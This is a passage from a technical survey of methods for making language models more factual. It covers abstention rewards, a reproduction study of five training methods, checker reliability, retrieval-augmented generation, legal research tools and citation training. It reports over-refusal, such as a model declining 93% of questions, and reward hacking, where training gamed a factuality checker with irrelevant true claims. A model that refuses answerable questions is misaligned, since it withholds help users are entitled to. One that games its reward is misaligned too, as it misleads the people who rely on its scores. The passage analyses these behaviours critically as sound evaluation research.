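Raising the reward for saying "I don't know" from −0.5 to 0 avoided 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 1.1 right ones. Raising it again to 0.5 avoided only 3.6 more wrong answers and lost 6.1 more right ones. The second result is about what would be expected from the thresholds, since the additional questions the policy declined to answer should be those it had a 50–75% chance of getting right.

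Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but their measure also counts abstentions as 0, since it subtracts wrong answers from right ones. If each abstention counted as half a right answer, a reward of 0.5 would score slightly higher than a reward of 0 (51.6 to 49.2). The best reward therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

Training on "I don't know" labels can also affect unrelated tasks. Wei and colleagues compared their method with R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in every sample. They trained on factual questions and tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

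| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning, including "I don't know" | 79.5% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| Ternary reward | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

The "I don't know" labels probably aren't the main cause of R-Tuning's apparent extreme over-refusal. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone also destroyed most of the model's mathematical ability, perhaps because it taught the model to answer without working through the problem. It is reasonable for a model that can solve only 16% of the problems to abstain on most of them. When the training data kept the model's reasoning, "I don't know" labels did little harm.

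Over-refusal also does more harm when the model can answer more of the questions correctly. The KnowRL model that refused 93% of SimpleQA questions lost seven right answers and avoided 407 wrong ones, because it could answer almost none of the questions correctly. On GSM8K, refusing every problem would lose 83 right answers for every 16 wrong ones avoided. Most of these experiments tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on hard questions, where abstaining loses few right answers. A stronger model has more right answers to lose, so developers should measure over-refusal on questions it already answers reliably.

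## Checking whether a factuality gain is real

Developers usually test their own methods, on models, questions and checkers they chose. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a study from October 2026, independently tested five such methods. Pratuat Amatya, Vinay Setty and two colleagues first repeated each method in its original set-up, then trained the same model with each method and compared the results on common tests. No method reproduced in full. On the common tests, the researchers found no method significantly better than the model without this training, except in two cases on long answers.

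FLAME and FactAlign train offline. FLAME uses DPO on ranked answers, while FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. KnowRL, FAITH and FactGRPO train online. KnowRL and FAITH reward short answers and give credit for refusals. FactGRPO is the study's name for the long-answer method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta.

### Repeating the original experiments

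| Method | Measure | Published | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Precision on biographies, standard training → FLAME | 42.3 → 47.9 | 51.6 → 54.2 |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard training | 51.2 | 37.7 |
| FactAlign, retrained | Change in F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9 → 4.6 | 2.0 → 5.7 |
| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
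| FAITH, without its retrieval step | Change in precision on questions classed as known | +1.2 | +0.3 |

In a replication, FLAME still improved accuracy, but by about half as much as published. Training on factuality pairs didn't raise precision on biographies, which was 54.6% before DPO and 54.2% afterwards. Ordinary training lowered it from 53.9% to 51.6%, so most of FLAME's advantage came from a smaller drop in precision. Lin and colleagues had also reported that FLAME preserved the model's ability to follow instructions, but this result did not replicate. However, the researchers had to substitute for Lin and colleagues' unreleased reward models and a judge that is no longer available, and they trained each version only once. Any of these could explain part of the lower win rate on instruction following.

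FactAlign's released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than its starting model. The version that the researchers trained themselves got worse, but it was a smaller model, and they left out the general-purpose data that FactAlign mixes into training. KnowRL's score rose as published, but it covers only the questions that the model attempts.

### Five methods on one model

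For the common tests, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. GPT-4o graded the short answers, and VeriScore checked biographies and answers to Alpaca-Fact, a set of general instructions that call for facts. The table gives SimpleQA results as counts out of 1,000 questions.

| Method | SimpleQA: right / wrong / abstained | TruthfulQA: right | Supported claims per biography | Precision on biographies |
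|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 / 154 / 812 | 41.6% | 12.0 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 32 / 117 / 851 | 42.4% | 10.6 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 32 / 155 / 813 | 43.5% | 11.7 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 32 / 146 / 822 | 40.3% | 11.3 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 52 / 534 / 414 | 23.1% | 10.1 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 49 / 951 / 0 | 17.0% | 0.4 | 37.4% |

A model's accuracy can rise even as it gives more wrong answers. FactGRPO's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 3.4% to 5.2%, but the model gave 380 more wrong answers and only 18 more right ones. FactGRPO also lost about 18 points on TruthfulQA, and FAITH lost about 25.

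Both exceptions appeared on biographies after the researchers removed irrelevant claims. FAITH's precision was then significantly higher than the untrained model's (37.2% against 28.3%), but its biographies averaged three words. FactGRPO's F1@K, which combines precision with the number of supported claims, was 0.342 against 0.325, a statistically significant gain but far smaller than the published ones.

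Reinforcement learning contributed very little to these results. Each online method begins with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. After that stage alone, FactGRPO's model already had 54 right answers on SimpleQA and scored 23.6% on TruthfulQA. Later training changed no method's accuracy on the short questions by more than 0.7 points.

### What the study can't rule out

These results may reflect the scaled-down versions of the methods more than the methods themselves. The researchers trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and trained only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues updated the whole model. The researchers predicted a much smaller gain before the evaluation, and they say the run shows only what a tenth of the training achieves.

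There is also evidence that longer training against a similar reward works. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a VeriScore reward, its hallucination rate fell by about a third, a drop much too large to be noise, though the model also became less helpful.

The common tests didn't test FLAME fairly either. FLAME requires the 8B model to answer the factual instructions itself, but the researchers fine-tuned it on answers from Llama 2 70B. They also trained each method only once on this model, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

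The study didn't test TruthRL or Binary RAR, the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues. Its findings may also not carry over to newer models, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dates from 2024. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published claims about language models on 20 models and found that 44% had largely stopped being true by September 2026.

Two of the four researchers work at Factiverse, a fact-checking company. Setty's *Short Biography* lists him as its founder and chief technology officer, and *Multilingual Fact-Checking at Scale* (Amatya and Setty, 2026) describes its system. The company could benefit if training alone doesn't make models reliable. But the study also criticises automatic fact checkers, and the researchers released their code and data, so others can check the work.

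The researchers contacted the teams behind all five papers about places where the released code differed from the paper. Only the FAITH team had replied when the study came out. They supplied missing data for the retrieval step and confirmed that one configuration file was lost. The other teams don't appear to have responded publicly.

### Higher precision from saying less

Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 claims. It is fairly sure of eight of them, which are true 95% of the time, and unsure of the other 12, which are true half the time. After training, it writes only the eight claims it is fairly sure of.

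| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 8 |
| Supported claims, on average | 13.6 | 7.6 |
| Precision | 68% | 95% |
| F1@K with K = 5 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| F1@K with K = 10 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| F1@K with K = 20 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Precision rises by 27 points, although the model has learned nothing new about the person and the reader gets six fewer true facts. Whether F1@K rises or falls depends on K, the number of supported claims needed for a full recall score. The shorter biography is better for a reader who wants a few reliable facts but worse for one who wants a full account. Only separate counts of true and false claims show this trade-off.

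KnowRL's released model refused 93% of 500 short questions from SimpleQA. The share of its answers that were right was 5.7% (2 of 35), up from 2.0% (9 of 449) for the original model, although it gave seven fewer right answers. If the original model had kept 35 of its answers at random, at least two of them would have been right about 15% of the time. The higher percentage is therefore weak evidence that the model learned which questions it could answer.

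How a study scores answers with no checkable claims can matter even more. Most of FAITH's answers to Alpaca-Fact are of this kind. Counting them as zero gives a precision of 10.1%. Leaving them out gives 78.1%, but that figure covers only about 13% of the answers.

### Irrelevant, repeated and mixed-up claims

A longer answer can also raise precision without being more useful. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model in an early FactGRPO run said it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 on the factual part of the reward. For Rangi Te Kanawa, the model gave facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. The researchers had left the relevance term out of that run, but adding it in a second run made no measurable difference. The term was worth at most 0.1, so a long list of true but irrelevant claims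 could easily outweigh it.

In the common tests, 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. The study presents this as reward hacking, but that was the lowest rate among the methods that gave long answers, and the highest was about 46%. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the number of supported claims per biography by 1.1 for FactGRPO and 1.4 for the untrained model. The reward credits such claims, but these figures don't show that training added any.

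For every model that answered at length, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. These drops are upper limits, because a language model chose which claims to remove, and people agreed with only 55% of its removals.

Checkers can also count the same fact twice. One biography got credit for calling Jessie Mae Brown Beavers "a community leader" and again for calling her "an community leader". *Core* (2024) describes a way to score only informative claims, which is meant to keep obvious and repeated ones from raising precision.

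Some errors are visible only when the answer is read as a whole. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of two men named Dick Hanley, one known for American football and the other for swimming. A biography that combines their lives is false, but it can score 100% on FActScore because Wikipedia supports each claim about one man or the other.

### Judge, evidence source and recall target

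Changing the judge can reverse a result. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested ways of making models more truthful by changing how they choose each token, without retraining them. One method adds a small trained network that adjusts the token probabilities. Three set-ups scored the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative:

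| Judge | Without the added network | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, default instructions | 59% | 60% | +1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, scoring guide | 83% | 80% | −3 |
| Qwen 235B | 70% | 49% | −21 |

The paper's text puts the effect of changing the instructions at 7 points, but these figures show 20 to 24. A developer would have reported a small improvement using only the first set-up and a large decline using only the last. Large effects are more likely to persist when the evaluation changes. In the reproduction study, a second judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades, but FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the untrained model.

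The evidence source can change which method looks best. The researchers rechecked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 points for the models that gave long answers, because Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model when checked against the web but above it when checked against Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant.

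The recall target K has no natural value. The researchers originally set it to the median number of claims across the models they were comparing, so each model's score depended on the others. The untrained model's F1@K on the same biographies fell from 0.44 to 0.33 as different sets of models raised K from 5 to 29. Adding a second FactGRPO run raised the median from 20 to 23, and at K = 23 FactGRPO's one significant gain disappeared. The researchers kept K at 20, but a gain that depends on this choice is weak evidence that factuality improved.

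Two labellers also audited VeriScore by judging 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Where they agreed, they found support for 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted, but also for 35% of those it had rejected. If these rates held for all biography claims, the untrained model's precision would be about 57%, not the 35% measured with VeriScore. This estimate is rough because it excludes claims on which the labellers disagreed, but an error of about 22 percentage points is larger than any gain in the common tests.

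### A checking procedure

The following steps would catch most of these problems.

1. **Fix the test in advance.** Choose the questions, judge, evidence source, K and treatment of empty answers before seeing any results, and keep the test questions out of training. Include cheap alternatives to training in the comparison. Sun found that asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reason before answering raised its TruthfulQA score from 61% to 73%, so a training method that gains 5 points on such a model may not be worth its cost.

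2. **Report every outcome.** For short questions, give the numbers of right, wrong and abstained answers. For long ones, give the numbers of supported and unsupported claims, before and after removing irrelevant and repeated ones, and the share of answers with no claims at all. Then compare answers of similar length, to see whether the gain remains when the model says as much as before.

3. **Change the checker.** Score the same answers with a judge from a different developer than the one used in training, and with another evidence source. Running the training checker again mostly tests whether the policy learned to satisfy it. Using another developer's judge matters more now than it used to, because Queen and Zou found that judges' preference for their own answers has grown stronger in newer models. It also helps to add a sentence with no factual content and see whether the score moves.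 *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) used this test on summaries, with additions such as "The summary entails information in the document."

4. **Have people check a sample.** They shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or what the checker decided. Sample accepted and rejected claims separately, as the VeriScore audit did, because the checker may make very different numbers of mistakes on each. A sample of 200 claims gives a margin of error of up to 7 points. People should also read some whole answers, to catch irrelevant material and biographies that mix up two people.

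5. **Calculate the uncertainty.** Both models answer the same questions, so only the questions on which they differ matter. If the new model alone is right on w of n questions and the old model alone is right on l, then

   gain = (w − l)/n, with a 95% margin of about 1.96 · √(w + l)/n

In Sun's test of having a model criticise and revise its answers, w was 68, l was 43 and n was 817, so the gain was 3.1 points, give or take 2.5. The same method had appeared to gain 12 points on 100 questions. Sun estimates that 817 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 4.8 points. For the same chance of detecting a 2-point gain, a test would need about 4,700 questions. For long answers, a program can estimate the confidence interval by drawing whole questions at random, with replacement, thousands of times and recalculating the gain each time. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.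 Drawing single claims instead would make it too narrow, because claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

6. **Repeat the training.** A confidence interval over questions says nothing about whether another training run would give the same model. Run the training at least three times with different random seeds, and report every run, including any that collapse.

7. **Test other skills.** Include general instructions, mathematics, creative writing and questions that come with a document. The last of these matters because a model trained to trust its parametric knowledge may start to ignore the text it is given. Include easy factual questions too, to catch over-refusal.

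## What retrieval at answer time fixes and what it leaves wrong

Unlike a factuality reward, retrieval can give a model facts that its weights don't contain. The model can still answer wrongly, either because the search failed or because it misused what the search found.

### From question to answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020) introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation" and connected a language model to a searchable store of text. A typical system has five steps. Suppose an employee asks a company chatbot how many days of unused leave carry over to next year.

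1. **Index.** In advance, developers split the company's documents into passages. A neural network computes an *embedding* for each one, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. **Query.** The same network computes an embedding of the employee's question. Some systems rewrite or expand the question first.
3. **Ranking.** The system scores each passage by multiplying the two embeddings number by number and adding up the results. If the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), a passage about leave at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and one about parking at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers. Many systems also match keywords, and have a slower model reorder the best candidates.
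4. **Input.** The system places the top few passages in the model's input, together with the question.
5. **Answer.** The model writes an answer, often with links to the passages.

The first step, splitting documents into passages, can lose the answer. If the handbook says "Five days carry over. After ten years of service, this rises to ten", a split between the two sentences leaves the second without any mention of days carrying over. Longer passages avoid this but bring in more irrelevant text.

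This pipeline searches once, with something close to the user's own words. That works badly for a question such as which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first, because the best matches will probably be pages about the series. A model that issues its own searches can look up the creator, then his films, then their dates, and arrive at *Grave of the Vampire*. The question comes from FACTS Search, one of four tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which was built at Google. Every model uses the same search engine, writes its own queries and determines when to stop. The 15 models tested averaged 3.2 to 4.7 searches per question. Developers can also train models to search better.

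### Recent, rare and private facts

Developers can add a page to an index at any time, while a model's weights stay fixed after training. GPT-5's training data ends in September 2024, so it needs retrieval for anything later. Private documents such as the leave policy were never in the training data. Keeping them in an index also lets a company control which documents can be used to answer each employee's questions, which is hard to do once a model has memorised them.

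Rare facts are different, because the training data often does contain them. For FACTS Parametric, a closed-book test, Cheng and colleagues collected 2,104 questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, and kept only those that five open-weight models all got wrong. One question is who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76% of the questions correctly, GPT-5 56% and Claude 4.5 Opus 31%. Newer models still have large gaps. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests recall in economically important fields.

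### When retrieval helps and when it hurts

The total error rate depends on how often the search succeeds and on what the model does in each case:

error rate = f · e₁ + (1 − f) · e₂

- f is the share of questions for which the search finds relevant text.
- e₁ is the error rate when it does.
- e₂ is the error rate when it doesn't.

Suppose the search finds relevant text for 80% of questions, and the model errs on 5% of those questions and 60% of the rest. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 16%. Three quarters of the errors come from the 20% of questions where the search failed, so improving how the model reads the retrieved text would help much less than improving the search or making the model more willing to abstain.

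| Change to the system | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Half as many errors when relevant text is found | 14% |
| Relevant text found 90% of the time | 10.5% |
| Half of the wrong answers after a failed search replaced by "I don't know" | 10% |

Whether a 16% error rate is an improvement depends on the subject. If the model would get 60% of questions about an obscure painter wrong from memory, retrieval removes most of the errors. For a famous painter, the model might get only 3% wrong from memory. If that rate stays the same when the search succeeds, but irrelevant passages raise it to 20% when the search fails, retrieval increases the overall error rate to 6.4%.

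Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that retrieval helped most on questions about little-known subjects, and that it sometimes misled models on questions about well-known subjects that they could answer from memory. Their paper, *When Not to Trust Language Models*, introduced PopQA and proposed searching only when the subject is obscure.

Obscure subjects can also be hard to search for. One part of FACTS Search consists of two-step questions about little-known subjects. For example, a model must identify a drug from its database number, then find the month in which European regulators gave it a special designation. Gemini models available when Cheng and colleagues wrote the questions got 30% right without search and only 38% with it.

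Later models search much better. On the full test of 1,884 questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 83.8% right and declined to answer 4.4%, which leaves about 12% wrong. Claude 4.5 Opus got fewer right (73.2%) but declined 16.9%, so about 10% were wrong. In March 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported a top score of 85.6%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The number of searches didn't explain the difference between models. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches per question, while o4 mini averaged 4.7 and got 66.2% right.

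### How often legal research tools fail

Law looks like a good use for retrieval, since the sources are written down and lawyers need citations. LexisNexis advertised its tool as giving "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested that tool and two from Thomson Reuters, and compared them with GPT-4 answering without retrieval.

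The researchers prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't pick questions after seeing which ones the tools failed. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned law that had changed or that differs between courts, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into the tools by hand between March and May 2024 and graded the answers themselves. A fourth person, who hadn't seen the others' grades, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with them on 85%.

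An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false claim or a claim that its cited source didn't support. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
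| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but this comparison makes retrieval look better than it is. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discouraged it from declining to answer. When Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered directly, their answers weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's, so much of their advantage came from answering less often.

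Westlaw's tool also wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to be wrong. If Lexis+ AI wrote 350-word answers and made mistakes at the same rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would contain a hallucination. Length could explain a little under half of the gap between 21% and 44%.

These figures don't measure the error rate in ordinary legal work, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions. They also describe products from early 2024. LexisNexis released a second version soon after the test, and the models behind such tools have improved a great deal since. The same kinds of mistake are likely to persist even after the error rates change.

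### Four kinds of remaining error

A ranking always has a top result, even when the index contains nothing useful. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named *Luther v. Locke*, a case whose plaintiff was called Luther. Another judge had written the opinion, and it wasn't notable. The citation was "hallucination-free" only in the sense that it linked to a real case.

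A system can also report that it found nothing. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles written by Thomson Reuters' lawyers, not cases or statutes, which probably explains most of its incomplete answers. These answers were unhelpful but did little harm.

Retrieval can find a document that has similar wording to the question but doesn't answer it. Lexis+ AI was asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, and used a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Sometimes the system has to work out what the question is about before it can search well. Ask Practical Law AI was asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depended on the law of negligence, but the system retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

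A source can also be about the right subject but no longer valid, or valid only elsewhere. This is especially common in law, where an overruled decision stays in the database and matches a question just as well as before. Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. The researchers suspect that it wrote the text first and then left out citations to cases flagged as bad law, which would mean the safeguard removed citations from the claims that most needed checking.

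A retrieved passage may contradict what the model learned in training. Ask Practical Law AI gave "undue burden" as the standard for abortion regulations, although the Supreme Court had overturned that decades-old rule in 2022. All three articles it cited discussed the reversal, and one mentioned it in the title. The model may have relied on what appeared more often in its training data, or it may have received only part of each article, and outsiders can't tell which.

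A model that always trusts the retrieved passage can also answer wrongly, because the search may have found a bad one. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions by whether the model can answer from memory and whether the passages contain the answer, and specifies the right behaviour for each case.

| | Passages contain the answer | Passages don't contain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model knows the answer** | Answer | Answer from memory and ignore the passages |
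| **Model doesn't know it** | Answer from the passages | Say "I don't know" |

The model has to work out for itself which case it is in, which is hard. Shin and colleagues train it with preference pairs for each case. In the bottom right cell, they rank even the correct answer below "I don't know", because without support it could only be a lucky guess. They also criticise earlier methods that can make a model abstain despite strong evidence, just because the evidence contradicts its memory.

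A model can misread a source even when retrieval finds the right one. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in things they made in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the game's owner, not the court's decision. In other answers, it stated the opposite of what a court had ruled. A reader can notice this mistake only by opening the source and understanding it, so Magesh and colleagues argue that it can be more dangerous than an invented case, which a quick search would expose.

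They also looked for the causes of each hallucination by comparing the answer with the list of documents the tool retrieved. The table converts their figures into shares of all 202 questions. One hallucination can have several causes, and the researchers didn't count conflicts with memory separately.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to find the best sources | 8% | 7% | 6% |
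| Source that doesn't apply | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| Error of reasoning or reading | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | 1% | 0% | under 1% |

Search failures affected Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool about equally. Almost all of the difference between the two tools came from how the model used the retrieved documents, so a better search engine would not have fixed the biggest problem with Westlaw's tool.

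### Faithfulness to a supplied document

Giving a model the right document tests how well it reads without also testing the search. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced the best-known test of this kind, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. The test has 1,719 prompts, according to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). People wrote requests for long answers, such as a summary of a medical study, and instructed the model to use only the document.

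An answer passes only if the document supports every factual claim in it. Judges also fail answers that avoid the request, such as one that summarizes a detailed report on renewable energy by saying only that wind power is clean and renewable but has some challenges.

The next table shows the results alongside those from the closed-book and search tests. Each test uses different questions, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

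| Model | Faithful to the document | Closed-book | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% | 62.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |

A model that knows more or searches better isn't necessarily more faithful to the document it is given. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor closed-book and 20 points higher with search, but 5 points lower on faithfulness. o3 answered three quarters of the search questions correctly, yet only about a third of its long answers were fully supported by the document. A single true sentence added from memory is enough to fail an answer, so a low faithfulness score doesn't mean that a model said many false things.

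The highest score in The Aggregate Digest in March 2026 was 76.2%, by GPT-5.2. It is not directly comparable to Gemini 2.0 Flash's leading score of 83.6% on the first version of the test, because the second version kept the prompts but replaced the three original judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

The judges are themselves unreliable. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers, about 79% of which were faithful. The precision and recall they report imply the following error rates:

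| Judge | Faithful answers wrongly failed | Unfaithful answers wrongly passed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 51% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 32% | 72% |

A judge that passed every answer would have agreed with people 79% of the time, though it would be useless for comparing models. If the judges made mistakes at these rates on the leaderboard, a model whose answers were all faithful would score only about 78%, barely above the current best. The error rates probably differ between models, but differences of a few points at the top may reflect the judges' mistakes more than how faithful the models' answers are.

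## Training models to search and to cite their sources

Developers can also train a model to search better, use what it finds and cite its sources. The first large systems of this kind appeared in 2021 and 2022 and combined retrieval with RLHF.

### Rating an answer with its sources attached

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. At each step, the model read a summary of the question and the current page, then issued a command, such as searching Bing, clicking a link or quoting a passage. The browser saved each quote with the page's title and site. When the model stopped browsing, it wrote a paragraph-length answer based on the saved quotes. Almost all the questions came from ELI5, a collection of Reddit posts asking for simple explanations.

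The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 browsing sessions by people. Raters then compared pairs of its answers, each with its quotes.

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters about the evidence directly. Their system, GopherCite, sends the user's question to Google and gives the resulting pages to a model with 280 billion parameters, which writes a short answer followed by a quote. For example, it answered that Scooby-Doo is a Great Dane and quoted a sentence about the cartoon as evidence. The system can restrict the quote to text that appears word for word in the source, so the model can't make one up.

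| | WebGPT | GopherCite |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The model writes queries and follows links | The user's question, unchanged |
| What raters saw | Two answers, each with its quotes | Two answers, each with a quote |
| What the training labels recorded | Which answer was better overall | Whether each answer was plausible and supported, and which was better |
| Comparisons used for the reward model | About 16,000 | 33,242 |
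| What the reward model predicted | The preferred answer | The preferred answer, and whether an answer was both plausible and supported |

An answer was "plausible" if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and "supported" if the quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Both reward models learned preferences with essentially the Bradley–Terry loss.

Nakano and colleagues argue that quotes make rating easier because checking whether a passage supports a claim mostly takes careful reading, while checking an arbitrary claim can take research and expertise. They add that clear instructions are easier to write for checking quotes, so raters agree more often. Menick and colleagues used short quotes instead of links to whole pages because the quotes are faster to check.

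### Choosing the best answer or declining

Both teams used their reward models for best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning. The table shows how often raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported. The short questions come from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

| Method | Short questions | ELI5 explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on well-rated answers | 50.4% | 36.4% |
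| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning, best of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (short) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Human-selected answers and evidence scored 83.5% on the short questions. With only 115 short questions and 121 explanations, the differences between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the gains from choosing among many answers are too large to be chance.

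WebGPT showed the same pattern. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to the imitation-trained model's single answer 68% of the time, but preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answer to it only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest that making 64 attempts let the system visit more pages and choose between them afterwards, and that reinforcement learning may have exploited the reward model more. However, best-of-64 sampling requires 64 attempts for every question, while most of the computation for reinforcement learning happens during training.

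Raters preferred WebGPT's best answers to those written by its human demonstrators 56% of the time. They preferred its best answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, even with the citations removed. These figures measure overall preference. Nakano and colleagues didn't directly measure how often the ELI5 answers contained hallucinations, because raters found subtle ones hard to spot.

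GopherCite can also reply "I don't know" if the best answer's reward is below a threshold. Developers can change the threshold without retraining the model. When it attempted 70% of questions, slightly over 90% of its short answers and 80% of its explanations were plausible and supported. The table converts these rates into approximate counts per 100 questions.

| | Good answers | Bad answers | Declined |
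|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions, all attempted | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Short questions, 70 attempted | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| Explanations, all attempted | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Explanations, 70 attempted | 56 | 14 | 30 |

On short questions, declining avoids 13 bad answers but loses 17 good ones, so it is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a good answer does good. On explanations, declining avoids 19 bad answers and loses 11 good ones, so it is worthwhile even if the harm is only 0.6 times the good.

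### Replacing the raters with a model

In *RAG-Reward*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for answers based on supplied documents, using labels from OpenAI's o3-mini instead of people. Twelve language models answered questions from web passages, described restaurants from structured data and summarised news articles. For each prompt, o3-mini compared two answers on hallucination, comprehensiveness and verbosity. For web questions, it also compared how well the answers referred to their sources. It then chose an overall winner, giving more weight to hallucination and comprehensiveness. This produced 35,000 training pairs.

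People checked 300 pairs and agreed with o3-mini on 81% of them. The reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with o3-mini on 84.3% of held-out pairs, compared with 75.9% for the best existing reward model tested. Part of that lead exists because the reward model learned o3-mini's particular preferences, and o3-mini also labelled the test pairs. If the reward model's disagreements with o3-mini were independent of o3-mini's disagreements with people, the reward model would agree with people on only about 71% of pairs.

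Zhang and colleagues then had the reward model choose the best of 16 answers to each prompt and fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the chosen answers. In 150 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's answers 66% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but an overall preference doesn't show whether the answers contained fewer unsupported claims or were just more complete.

### Why a supported answer can still be false

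GopherCite's answers were no more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Menick and colleagues explain that an answer can be rated "supported" because a document backs it, even if the answer is false. For example, a passage about a fictional world can support a false answer about the real one.

WebGPT did better than GPT-3 on the same test. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. Nakano and colleagues credit Bing's filtering and their instructions to prefer trustworthy sources. WebGPT still sometimes relied on bad sources. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

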